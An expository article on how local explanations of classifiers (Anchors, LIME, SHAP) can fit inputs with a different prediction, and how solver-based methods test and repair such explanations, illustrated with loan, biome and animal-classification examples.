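# Explanations that also fit a different prediction, and what this means for safety-critical use

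## What it means for an explanation to fit a different prediction

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a loan application "approve" or "decline", or a photograph "rainforest" or "savannah". Classifiers that machine learning fits to examples are often too complicated for anyone to read, so researchers have built methods that explain single predictions, usually by naming a few features of the input. Such an explanation can be true of one input and also of another that the classifier puts in a different class.

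*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) illustrates the problem with a fictional bank. The bank declines Clive's loan application and explains that his age range is 30–45 and his income range is 50K–70K. It has just approved his friend Bessie's application and given her the same two reasons, so Clive sues every bank that uses the system.

Nobody in the story lies, since both applicants do fall within the stated age and income ranges. But a classifier always returns the same class for the same input, so the two applications must differ, perhaps in a feature the bank did not mention, such as debts, or in the exact age or income within those ranges. That difference decided the outcome, and the explanation leaves it out. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use the story to criticize model-agnostic methods such as LIME and Anchors, which query a model from outside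 without using its internal structure.

### Covering, counterexamples and sufficiency

A classifier κ takes inputs with m features, each with its own set of possible values. The feature space F contains every combination of those values, including combinations that never occur in the world. An instance is an input v and the class c that κ predicts for it. In the simplest case, an explanation of the instance consists of a set X of features and their values in v.

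An explanation covers an input when everything the explanation states is true of that input. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, treat this as a yes-or-no test: an input passes if it agrees with the explanation on every cited feature, and the other features may take any value at all. A counterexample is an input that the explanation covers but to which the classifier gives a different class. A sufficient explanation has no counterexample among the inputs considered. When those inputs are the whole feature space, the condition reads:

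> for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

This condition is demanding because it must hold for every covered input. One covered input of another class refutes it, so even a million covered inputs of class c do not establish it unless they are all the covered inputs.

Adding a feature to X can only help, because it shrinks the set of covered inputs. If X contains all the features, the explanation covers only v and is trivially sufficient. So every input with a fixed list of features, such as a row of a table, has a sufficient explanation, and the difficulty is finding a short one. Researchers therefore look for abductive explanations, which are sufficient sets of feature values that stop being sufficient if any feature is dropped.

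When inputs vary in length, even the whole input may not be a sufficient explanation. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the one-word review "great". If explanations are stretches of text, the longest possible explanation is the entire review, which also fits the review "not great". The paper proves that a method can give sufficient explanations for all inputs exactly when no input is contained, as a selectable part, in an input of another class. Real data often violate this condition. In MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 25 of the 183 molecules are part of a larger molecule with the opposite label. No explanation that points to a part of such a molecule can be sufficient for any classifier that gets the labels right.

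### The classifier "x1 or x2"

A classifier with two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, is enough to illustrate all of this. It returns 1 if at least one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev implement it as a tiny neural network that computes x1 + x2 − 0.5, replaces a negative result with zero, and returns class 1 if the outcome is positive. The instance to explain is the input (1,0), for which the network computes 0.5 and returns class 1.

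| Input (x1, x2) | Class | Does "x1 = 1" cover it? | Does "x2 = 0" cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the explained input | 1 | yes | yes |
| (1,1) | 1 | yes | no |
| (0,1) | 1 | no | no |
| (0,0) | 0 | no | yes |

The explanation "x1 = 1" is sufficient because both inputs it covers get class 1. The explanation "x2 = 0" is also true of (1,0), but it has a counterexample, (0,0), which it covers and which gets class 0.

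A cited feature can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. At the input (1,1), "x1 = 1" is again sufficient, but changing x1 to 0 would not change the class, because "x2 = 1" is also sufficient. Cooper and Amgoud use this input to show that one prediction can have several abductive explanations, here "x1 = 1" and "x2 = 1".

*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who is employed, rents a flat in the city centre and applies for a loan. The classifier accepts an applicant only if the person is employed and is either a man or a property owner, so it rejects her. "Not male and not an owner" is a sufficient explanation, because with those two values fixed, no change of job or address leads to acceptance. Suppose the bank cites only the lack of property. That is true, and Alice would have got the loan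 if she had owned a flat. But the bank's explanation also fits an employed man who rents, and the classifier accepts him. Comparing the two cases shows that Alice's sex played a part in her rejection, which the bank's explanation left out.

### Same explanation, or merely a true one

In the loan story the bank gave the same explanation twice, but a counterexample does not require this. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) distinguishes the two situations using a classifier that names the biome in a landscape photograph. The classifier labels one picture "savannah", with the explanation "contains a zebra".

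Suppose another picture also receives the explanation "contains a zebra", but the label "rainforest". Dasgupta and colleagues call this a failure of consistency, because two inputs receive the same explanation and different predictions. Detecting it requires only a record of each input's explanation and prediction. Now suppose the rainforest picture has a zebra in it but received the explanation "contains a baobab tree". The two explanations differ, so consistency holds, but "contains a zebra" is still true of a picture with a different label, which is a failure of sufficiency.

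An explanation should at least be true of the input it accompanies. If it is, every failure of consistency is also a failure of sufficiency. Weinbauer and colleagues use a deliberately silly method to show that the reverse does not hold. Suppose every text in a collection contains a comma and a full stop. The method highlights the comma when the classifier finds a text positive and the full stop when it finds a text negative. Texts with different predictions never share an explanation, so the method is consistent. But its explanations are not sufficient, because "contains a comma" is also true of every negative text. A reader could work out the prediction from the highlighted mark but would learn nothing about what in the text led to it.

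Marques-Silva and Ignatiev support their loan story with measurements from *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019). These measurements count failures of sufficiency, such as an explanation for calling a pit viper a reptile that also covers a toad. They don't measure whether the toad would have received the same explanation, and the loan story depends on that. Dasgupta and colleagues also turn both properties into numerical scores, but the implication between the properties doesn't carry over to the scores, because either score can be higher.

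Testing an explanation for sufficiency requires knowing which inputs it covers. This is easy for a rule with stated ranges, but harder for methods that give each feature a weight, such as LIME, because the region where the weights are supposed to hold is sometimes unspecified. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore examine only the consistency of such methods.

"Consistency" has other meanings in the literature. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses the word to mean that a method returns the same explanation each time it runs on the same input. A method could pass that test and still give Bessie and Clive the same reasons for opposite decisions.

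### Instability is the reverse problem

Much research on unreliable explanations concerns a different defect, in which the prediction stays the same and the explanation changes. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani and Abid (2017) constructed pairs of images that look identical to a person and get the same label from the network, but have widely different explanations. The changes to an image need not be malicious. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), adding random noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably, most of all for LIME and for a method that covers up parts of the image.

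Tests for instability are poor at finding counterexamples, and some exclude them by design. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of systems that detect attacks in network traffic, slightly altered the traffic statistics of 100 observations and compared the explanations before and after. It kept an altered input only if the predicted class stayed the same and the model's confidence changed by no more than 0.05. This filter makes sense for testing whether explanations change without cause, but it also discards every input that could have been a counterexample.

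Explanations may score well on stability and still have the problem in the loan story. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a common definition of stability as "how similar the explanations are for similar instances". If Bessie and Clive have similar applications, the bank's identical explanations score very well by this definition, even though they should have differed because the decisions did.

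### Two senses of "nearby"

People often describe counterexamples as nearby inputs with a different prediction, but "nearby" can mean two things. It can mean that an input shares the features cited in the explanation, even if it differs in everything else. For example, two applicants aged 30–45 who earn 50K–70K can have entirely different jobs, debts and families. It can also mean that an input is a small distance from the explained one. For yes-or-no features, distance is usually measured by the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two inputs differ. For an image, it might be the largest change to any pixel.

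*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example in which the two senses differ. The classifier returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3 is 1. At the input (1,0,0) it returns 0. One explanation for this output is "x2 = 0".

- The input (1,0,1) differs from the explained one in a single feature, shares x2 = 0 and gets class 1. It is a counterexample, and near in both senses.
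- The input (0,0,1) differs in two of the three features, but shares x2 = 0 and gets class 1. It is just as much a counterexample.
- The input (1,1,0) differs in a single feature and gets class 1. It is no counterexample, because "x2 = 0" is false of it.

The last input still shows that changing x2 alone would alter the prediction, which is a reason to mention x2 in an explanation. Only the covered inputs show that mentioning x2 is not enough. The abductive explanation here is "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0".

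Some researchers require both kinds of nearness. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) both define a distance-restricted explanation, in which the cited features keep their values and the others may vary only as long as the whole input stays within a distance ε of the original. A counterexample is then an adversarial example (a small alteration that changes the predicted class) that also leaves the cited features unchanged. Work on neural networks such as *FAME* (2026) uses this version and calls its results abductive explanations as well.

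The restriction can change which explanations are sufficient. In the earlier example, "x1 or x2" at the input (1,1), a sufficient explanation over the whole feature space has to cite at least one feature, because (0,0) gets the other class. Within Hamming distance 1, the only inputs are (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0), which are all class 1, so an explanation that cites no features is sufficient. A claim of sufficiency therefore means little unless we know which inputs it covers. There are also arguments for leaving some inputs out, and Liu and Lorini allow a model of a classifier to exclude impossible ones, such as a pregnant man.

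### What a counterexample refutes

A counterexample shows that the cited features do not settle the prediction, but the prediction may still be correct. The model in that example correctly classified the toad as an amphibian and the pit viper as a reptile. Its explanation for the viper was faulty because the cited features do not distinguish the two animals.

The same holds for explanations given in words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and adds that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will expect the same answer for starfish. If the model answers "no", it is right about starfish, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures whether explanations lead people to expect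 what the model actually does on other inputs, regardless of whether its answers are accurate.

A counterexample also doesn't show that the cited features are irrelevant. Alice's lack of property did matter, but the acceptance of a man who rents shows that something else mattered too. The missing feature must be one on which he and Alice differ, which narrows down what it could be.

An explanation can be sufficient even when the decision it explains is unjustified. "Not male and not an owner" is a sufficient explanation of Alice's rejection because it has no counterexamples, but it describes a bank that discriminates against women.

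How serious a counterexample is also depends on what the explanation was meant to claim. A method meant to find a sufficient set of features has failed if there is even one counterexample. A method meant only to list influential features, or to find a rule that holds for most inputs, has not strictly failed. Clive could hardly be expected to know which kind of explanation he was getting. The bank told him that it had declined his application "because" of his age and income, and anyone told that would naturally assume that the bank also declines other applicants of the same age and income.

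## How sampling-based methods leave room for counterexamples

Proving that an explanation has no counterexample means accounting for every input it covers, and there are usually far too many to try one by one. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations. Anchors, LIME and SHAP instead query the model on a limited number of altered inputs and build the explanation from its outputs. Because they need only these outputs, they work with almost any model, but they leave most of the covered inputs untested.

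### How Anchors finds a rule

Of these methods, Anchors comes closest to looking for sufficient explanations. It returns a rule made of conditions that are true of the explained input, such as "no capital gain or loss, and never married" for a prediction that someone earns at most $50,000 a year. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, judge a rule by its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same class as the explained one. For a model f, an input x and a rule A:

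> precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D(z | A)

Here D(z | A) is a distribution of altered inputs that all satisfy the rule. The paper sets the required precision at 0.95, which is also the default in the Alibi software library, according to Seldon's documentation of the method, *Anchors*.

Computing the precision exactly is infeasible for an arbitrary model, so Ribeiro and colleagues require only that a rule reach the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, with δ set to 0.05. If several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, the share of inputs drawn from D that satisfy the rule. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes speeding up the search by reusing earlier rules, keeps this definition.

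The search runs as follows:

1. It starts from the empty rule, which has no conditions and covers every input.
2. It forms candidate rules by adding one more condition that is true of the explained input.
3. For each candidate it draws altered inputs, holding the rule's features fixed, and asks the model to classify them.
4. It divides the sampling effort among the candidates with a bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best of several options with few trials. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It goes on sampling the leader and its closest rival until the leader's lower bound exceeds the rival's upper bound, give or take a small tolerance.
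5. It keeps the best candidates (ten, in the paper) and checks them against the threshold, drawing more samples where the interval still straddles 0.95.
6. It repeats the process with longer rules and finally returns the qualifying rule with the highest coverage.

The search must end, because a rule that fixes every feature always passes. Adding conditions can never increase a rule's coverage, so a search that prefers high coverage tends to select rules with just enough conditions to pass. A further condition might remove the remaining counterexamples, but the method does not require it once a rule passes.

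The extreme case is the empty rule, which has no conditions. Suppose a model flags 2% of card payments as fraud. For an unflagged payment, the empty rule has a precision of 98%, so Anchors can return it as the explanation. But the rule also covers every payment that the model flags. According to Seldon, empty rules can be typical of very imbalanced datasets.

### Where the samples come from

For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the rule's conditions and sample "the rest of the row as a whole" from a validation dataset, a set of records kept apart from the training data. In each sample, the features the rule leaves free all come from one real record, so the method never tests a combination of their values that is absent from the dataset. Alibi samples these features from training data instead.

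The samplers for other kinds of data are quite different. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those similar to the originals. For images, they cover the regions outside the rule with another picture, and they admit that the results are quite unrealistic. A precision figure always depends on the sampler, so two samplers can give different figures for the same rule and model.

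### What a precision of 95% allows

Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no features and a rule fixes three of them. The other seven can take 2⁷ = 128 combinations. If all of these are equally likely, a rule with six counterexamples has a precision of 122/128, or 95.3%, and passes a 95% threshold. A seventh counterexample would lower precision to 94.5%, and the rule would fail. With thirty features and three fixed, the rule covers about 134 million inputs, and it could pass with up to 6.7 million counterexamples.

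This allowance remains even when there is no sampling error. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) calculate precision exactly, by counting inputs. Their example is a small tree with three features and 32 possible inputs. Fixing one feature leaves 16 inputs, 15 of which get the explained class, so the explanation has a precision of 93.75% and passes their threshold of 93%. Fixing a second feature would remove the counterexample, leaving four inputs, all of the explained class.

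Real records can be counterexamples too. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on a model that predicts income from census data. For one record, a 38-year-old married man in farming, the model predicted an income of at most $50,000. With the precision threshold at 0.95, the rule used his level of education, his lack of capital gains and a statistical weight that the census assigns to each record. Of the 1,690 test records that satisfied the rule, the model put 35 in the higher income class, so the rule's precision was 98%, above the threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the rule covered 7,438 test records and had 389 counterexamples.

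### Counterexamples that samples miss

Suppose the class changes only when two of the free features are both present. Each is present in 5% of the data, independently of the other, so both are present in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of samples, and the sampled precision is 99.75%. But in the feature space, where every combination counts once, both features are present in a quarter of the covered inputs, so the rule fails for a quarter of the inputs it covers.

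A sample of 1,000 inputs contains 2.5 counterexamples on average and has about an 8% chance (0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. Anchors may well stop sooner, since it only has to establish with enough confidence that the precision is above 95%. A batch of 100, the default size in Alibi, contains no counterexample about 78% of the time. Finding one would not change the outcome, because a rule with two or three exceptions in 1,000 samples still passes.

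Further sampling reduces the risk of missing rare combinations, but only if the sampler can produce them. If the two features never occur together in the validation data, no number of samples drawn from it will reveal the problem, and the estimated precision will be 100%.

Adding a feature to a sufficient explanation never creates a counterexample, but adding one to a rule can lower its precision. Suppose the explained input has one of the two rare features. If the rule also requires that feature, every sample has it, and the class changes whenever the other is present, which happens 5% of the time. The precision falls from 99.75% to 95% because the same counterexamples make up a larger share of the inputs the rule covers. Izza and colleagues point out that standard methods for shortening an explanation therefore cannot guarantee a minimal result when the requirement is a level of precision.

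The search settings also matter. Seldon's *anchor tabular distributed*, a reference page for Alibi, gives looser defaults than the original paper, with δ at 0.1 instead of 0.05 and one candidate kept at a time instead of ten. Alibi also groups numerical features into ranges, and sometimes no rule built from them reaches the precision threshold. It then returns the best rule that failed, so users have to check the precision reported with each rule.

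A better search makes rules more precise but can still leave counterexamples. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) describes a method that finds the best rule of a given length for a set of samples, instead of building a rule step by step. Its rules were more precise than those of Anchors on all 25 benchmarks, but their error was still 20% or more on five.

### Why LIME's range is unclear

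LIME does not return a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to imitate a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one input with a simple linear one. For a text, it works like this:

1. It makes altered copies of the text by removing words at random.
2. It asks the model for the probability of the class in question for each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight declines.
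4. It picks a small number K of words and fits a linear model to the weighted results, so that each chosen word has a coefficient.

The user gets a short list of words with positive or negative coefficients. In a medical example from the paper, "sneeze" and "headache" count towards a prediction of flu, and "no fatigue" counts against it.

A user can't tell from such a list which other inputs it applies to. The weights in step 3 decline smoothly and never reach zero, so there is no boundary at which the explanation stops applying. The user sees neither σ nor the distance measure, and even with both would find it hard to judge whether a new text was close enough.

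The Anchors paper illustrates this with the word "not". For the review "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive coefficient because the word contributes to the model's positive prediction. Someone who applied the same coefficient to a review containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make it more positive. The rule that Anchors finds for the first review requires both "not" and "bad", so a reader can see that it doesn't apply to the second.

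LIME adds to the problem by altering texts only through removing words, so its linear model is never fitted to a text with an added word. For the one-word review "great", removing words can only produce an empty text. The samples therefore cannot include "not great", although it is the obvious input to test.

LIME can give the same explanation for opposite predictions. Dasgupta and colleagues show this with a model of two numerical features that returns 1 if both have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) differ only in the sign of the first feature and get different classes, but LIME explains both by giving the second feature an importance of 0.44 and the first none. The first feature appears irrelevant because small changes to it near either input don't change its sign.

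Sampling also introduces random variation. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it because distant samples carry little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that the sampling can make LIME's explanations statistically uncertain. The original LIME paper suggests estimating how well the linear model fits the samples and showing the user the result. This would expose a poor fit, such as when the model being explained is highly non-linear even near the input, but it would not show how far a good fit extends.

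Ignatiev and colleagues tested LIME's lists for counterexamples by treating each list as a rule that fixes the values of the listed features. They made each list as long as a sufficient explanation they had already computed for the same input, so that LIME could include enough features. A counterexample in this test shows that the list is unsafe to read as a rule, though LIME's designers never claimed it was one.

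### Complete SHAP values determine the prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP also gives each feature a number, its Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the input's features one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected output. Because the order can matter, it averages each feature's changes over all orders.

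The classifier "x1 or x2" is small enough to work through. If all four inputs are equally likely, its average output is 0.75. Take the input (1,0):

- Revealing x1 = 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing x2 = 0 then changes nothing.
- Revealing x2 = 0 first lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5, and revealing x1 = 1 then raises it to 1.

The averages are +0.375 for x1 and −0.125 for x2. They add up to 0.25, exactly the difference between the average output and the actual output of 1. This holds for every input. If φ₀ is the average output and φ₁ to φₘ are the values of the m features, then:

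> φ₀ + φ₁(x) + … + φₘ(x) = f(x)

Dasgupta and colleagues use this equation to prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. If two inputs have the same explanation, their SHAP values have the same sum. Since φ₀ is the same for all inputs, their outputs and classes must also be equal. A bank that gave Bessie and Clive complete and exact SHAP values could not have given them identical explanations for opposite decisions.

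The proof is short because anyone who knows φ₀ can recover the output by adding the complete set of SHAP values to it. This doesn't make the explanation sufficient, because another applicant with Clive's income can have a different SHAP value for income, depending on their other features. The proof also assumes that all the values refer to the same output. In a model with several classes, the values for one class's score determine only that score, which may not be enough to tell which class scored highest.

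Exact SHAP values are difficult to calculate, so Lundberg and Lee propose approximations such as Kernel SHAP. It fits a linear model much as LIME does, but with weights chosen to yield Shapley values, and it forces the total to match the output. The total can then be exact even when the individual values are rough estimates. Those values also depend on how one defines the expected output when only some features are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the mathematical argument for SHAP leaves this choice open and that the choice has consequences.

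### What a list of top features loses

People often look only at the few features with the largest values, and then the equation no longer guarantees that identical explanations come with identical predictions. Suppose a model with ten features has an average score of 0.5 and approves loans when the score is above 0.5. Two applicants both have values of +0.10 for age and +0.08 for income. The first applicant's other eight features have values of −0.01 each, which gives a score of 0.60 and an approval. The second applicant's are −0.03 each, which gives 0.44 and a rejection. A list of the top two features and their values would be identical for both applicants.

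Dasgupta and colleagues tested a similar reduction on models made of many small decision trees. They kept only the five features with the largest SHAP values and recorded whether each value was positive or negative. They then estimated the consistency score, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction.

| Dataset | Number of classes | Uniqueness | Consistency score |
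|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 2 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Chess | 17 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Avila (medieval handwriting) | 12 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Bank marketing | 2 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Adult (income) | 2 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Covertype (forest cover) | 7 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

Uniqueness is high when few inputs share an explanation. The estimate counts an explanation that appears only once as a failure because there is nothing to compare it with, which may largely explain the low score for heart disease. But in the forest data, almost every input shared its explanation with another, and two inputs with the same explanation got the same class only about four times in ten. Leaving out features and reducing the values to their signs both contribute to this low agreement, but the test does not separate their effects.

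Complete, unrounded SHAP values have a true score of 1, but the same estimate gives them at most 0.03 on all six datasets because hardly any two inputs have exactly the same values. Perfect consistency is easy to achieve when nearly everyone gets a different explanation, and it is little help in predicting the result for the next applicant. Rounding the values makes explanations recur, but the proof then no longer holds because small differences can add up. With values rounded down to one decimal place, the score was 0.95 for the income data and 0.68 for the forest data.

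### High precision without certainty

Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor as a rule under which the prediction is "(almost) always" the same, and Anchors guarantees even that only with some probability. A single toad that satisfies the rule for a pit viper therefore does not refute the rule. The rule fails only if such cases make up more than 5% of the inputs that the sampler draws.

There are good reasons to accept this limitation. Anchors works for translation systems and image classifiers as well as for tables, and its rules make clear which inputs they cover, unlike LIME's lists. On test data from three tabular datasets, with three types of model each, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. Users who need higher precision can raise the threshold, although the rules then tend to become longer and cover fewer inputs. For one person whom a model gave a 57% probability of earning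 over $50,000, Anchors needed nine of twelve possible conditions, and the rule applied to hardly anyone else.

The method's designers also acknowledge that two rules with different predictions may cover the same input, in which case at least one of the rules has a counterexample. They consider this unlikely, but if it happened, they would warn the user and perhaps raise the threshold. Alibi returns each rule with sampled inputs that satisfy it but get a different class. A bank that used Alibi could have looked at some of the exceptions before writing to Clive.

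This defence works only if the reader sees the qualification. Seldon illustrates the method with the explanation that Hugo earns more than £50,000 because he is married and between 35 and 45 years old. This explanation has the same form as the reason Clive's bank gave him, and nothing in it suggests that one in twenty people who fit the description might get the other prediction.

Average precision also doesn't show which inputs are the exceptions. In the example with two rare features, the rule holds for 99.75% of the sampled inputs but fails for every input that has both features. If the inputs were loan applicants, the rule would always be wrong about the same group of people.

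## Finding a counterexample with a solver and repairing the explanation

Sampling reveals an exception to a rule only if it happens to draw one. A solver searches for exceptions directly. It is a program that takes a set of logical or arithmetic constraints and either returns values that satisfy them all or proves that there are none. To test an explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues give the solver three things:

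- the model, written as constraints that tie each input to its class
- the explanation
- the statement that the model does *not* predict the explained class

Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the explanation is sufficient over the whole feature space. For Clive's rejection, the solver would search for an applicant aged 30–45 with an income of 50K–70K whom the model approves, and Bessie would be a solution.

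A single solver query determines whether a rule has a counterexample, with no precision threshold or sampling error. If a rule fails only when two rare features occur together, the solver finds such an input even if the data contain none. However, the method needs the model's internal structure, whereas Anchors and LIME need only its outputs.

### A model of seven small trees

Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrate the test on a model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model adds up the scores of small decision trees, called boosted trees, and predicts the class with the highest score. To keep the example simple, each class has only one tree, and each tree checks only one feature.

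| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

A pit viper has a tail, a backbone and venom, but no feathers, legs, fins or milk. Its reptile score is 0.0290 and its other six scores are all negative, so the model classifies it correctly. Anchors explains the prediction by "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". (The paper lists the viper without teeth, which is odd for a snake with fangs but harmless here, because no tree asks about teeth.)

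The toad satisfies all four conditions. It has no tail, which gives "amphibian" a score of 0.0079, and no venom, which gives "reptile" −0.0445. The other classes score lower still, so the model predicts "amphibian". The toad is in the original dataset, so the counterexample is real.

There are many other counterexamples. No tree tests for hair either, so the rule constrains the model only through milk and fins. The other five tests have 32 possible combinations of outcomes, and only three lead to "reptile". The remaining 29 are counterexamples, including ordinary birds, which have no hair, milk, teeth or fins but score 0.2853 for their feathers.

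The model is straightforward to translate into constraints. The amphibian tree becomes two statements: if the animal has a tail, the amphibian score is −0.0547, and if it has none, the score is 0.0079. A deeper tree becomes one such statement for each path from its root to a leaf. If a class has several trees, an equation adds up their scores. For numerical features, each threshold in the trees, such as "age below 30", becomes a yes-or-no variable. "The prediction is reptile" means that the reptile score exceeds each of the other six, so its negation means that some other score is at least as high.

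### Removing features one at a time

The same query can build a sufficient explanation from scratch. The deletion algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with all the feature values of the input, which together are always sufficient.
2. Take out one feature and ask the solver for a counterexample to what remains.
3. If there is none, leave the feature out for good. If there is one, put the feature back.
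4. Go on until every feature has had its turn.

The result is an abductive explanation, and no feature that stays in it needs a second test. Suppose the solver finds a counterexample when the algorithm tries to remove "no feathers". Later removals only make the explanation cover more inputs, so removing "no feathers" would still allow the same counterexample. The animal data has 17 features, so the algorithm makes 17 queries, although there are 131,072 possible sets of features.

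The idea is much older than machine learning models of this kind. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace it to work from the early 1990s on sets of constraints that contradict each other, and mention an argument that the idea is implicit in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* of 1843.

Explanations with a guarantee can be very short. For a bear, the algorithm first removes "no feathers", since milk alone gives "mammal" a score of 0.3615, higher than any other class can reach. It then tries to remove milk, but the solver returns a feathered animal without milk, which the model classifies as a bird. The algorithm therefore keeps milk and removes every other feature, leaving the explanation "gives milk". This explanation holds for every input in the feature space, including animals that don't exist, such as milk-giving ones with feathers and six legs.

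### Repairing a flawed explanation

After a solver refutes an explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues repair it with the deletion algorithm, testing the features outside the flawed explanation first and the features it cites last. If they discarded the explanation and ran the algorithm without this ordering, the result might have little in common with the original.

A hypothetical bank approves applicants who have no debts and either have a job or own a home. One applicant meets all three conditions, and the explanation for the approval is "has a job". A person with a job and debts is a counterexample, because the bank would reject them. To repair the explanation, the algorithm starts with all three conditions and removes those that aren't needed. It first removes home ownership, because having a job and no debts is enough for approval. It must keep the other two conditions, so the repaired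 explanation is "has a job and no debts". If the algorithm had tested the job first, it would have removed that condition and ended up with "owns a home and has no debts", which no longer contains the original reason.

For the pit viper, the repair first removes features the model never uses, such as "lays eggs". The table lists the remaining tests in the order the features appear in the animal's record, except that the two features from Anchors' rule come last. Each row compares the lowest possible score for "reptile" with the highest possible score for any other class.

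| Feature tested | Lowest reptile score | Highest rival score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feathers | 0.0290 | 0.2853 (bird) | keep |
| Backbone | 0.0290 | 0.1088 (invertebrate) | keep |
| Venomous | −0.0445 | −0.0537 (mammal) | remove |
| No legs | −0.0445 | 0.1842 (bug) | keep |
| Tail | −0.0445 | 0.0079 (amphibian) | keep |
| No milk | −0.0445 | 0.3615 (mammal) | keep |
| No fins | −0.0445 | 0.1946 (fish) | keep |

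The repaired explanation also omits hair and teeth, because they do not affect any score. It is "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail".

The explanation is sufficient even though it omits venom, the only feature the reptile tree tests. With the six cited features fixed, no other class can score above −0.0537, while "reptile" scores 0.0290 with venom and −0.0445 without it, so the model predicts "reptile" either way. In effect, the explanation lists the features that rule out the other classes.

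The order of the tests matters here too. If the algorithm tests the tail before the venom, it drops the tail, because a venomous animal scores 0.0290 as a reptile and at most 0.0079 as an amphibian even without a tail. It then has to keep the venom, which gives a different abductive explanation with "venomous" in place of "a tail".

"No legs" is stricter than necessary, since the model only checks whether the animal has six. The algorithm can drop a feature entirely but cannot allow it several values, so an abductive explanation may cover fewer inputs than it safely could. The model also classifies a four-legged lizard that otherwise matches the viper as a reptile, but the explanation does not cover the lizard.

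Testing the cited features last does not guarantee the closest repair. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3 and x4 are both 1. At the input (1,1,1,1), the flawed explanation is "x1 = 1". If the algorithm tests x2 first, it removes x2, because x3 and x4 still guarantee the class. It must then keep x3 and x4, and finally it removes x1. The resulting explanation, "x3 = 1 and x4 = 1", shares no features with the original, although adding "x2 = 1" would have been enough. Ignatiev and colleagues accept this because finding the smallest change is much harder in several settings.

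### Shortening explanations that are too long

Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation "optimistic" if it has a counterexample, and "pessimistic" if it is sufficient but contains features it does not need. "Has hair and gives milk" would be a pessimistic explanation for the bear. The deletion algorithm refines a pessimistic explanation by starting from it instead of from the whole input, so there are fewer features to test and the result is always part of the original explanation.

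Even models that people regard as easy to read, such as decision trees, need this treatment. The conditions on the path to a tree's answer are always sufficient to explain it, but some may be unnecessary. For example, suppose a tree for "x1 or x2" tests x2 first. For the input (1,0), the path is "x2 = 0 and x1 = 1", although "x1 = 1" is enough. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments in which often more than 80% of a tree's paths were longer than necessary.

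### Contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation answers the question why the model predicted this class. A contrastive explanation answers why it did not predict another, by naming features whose change could alter the result. Formally, it is a set Y of features that meets the following condition and stops meeting it if any feature is dropped:

> for some x in F: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

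The same solver check and deletion algorithm work here. If the solver finds a counterexample with a set of features fixed, changing some of the other features can alter the class. If it finds none, the fixed features are sufficient. The deletion algorithm starts with all features free and fixes them one at a time, as long as a different class remains possible.

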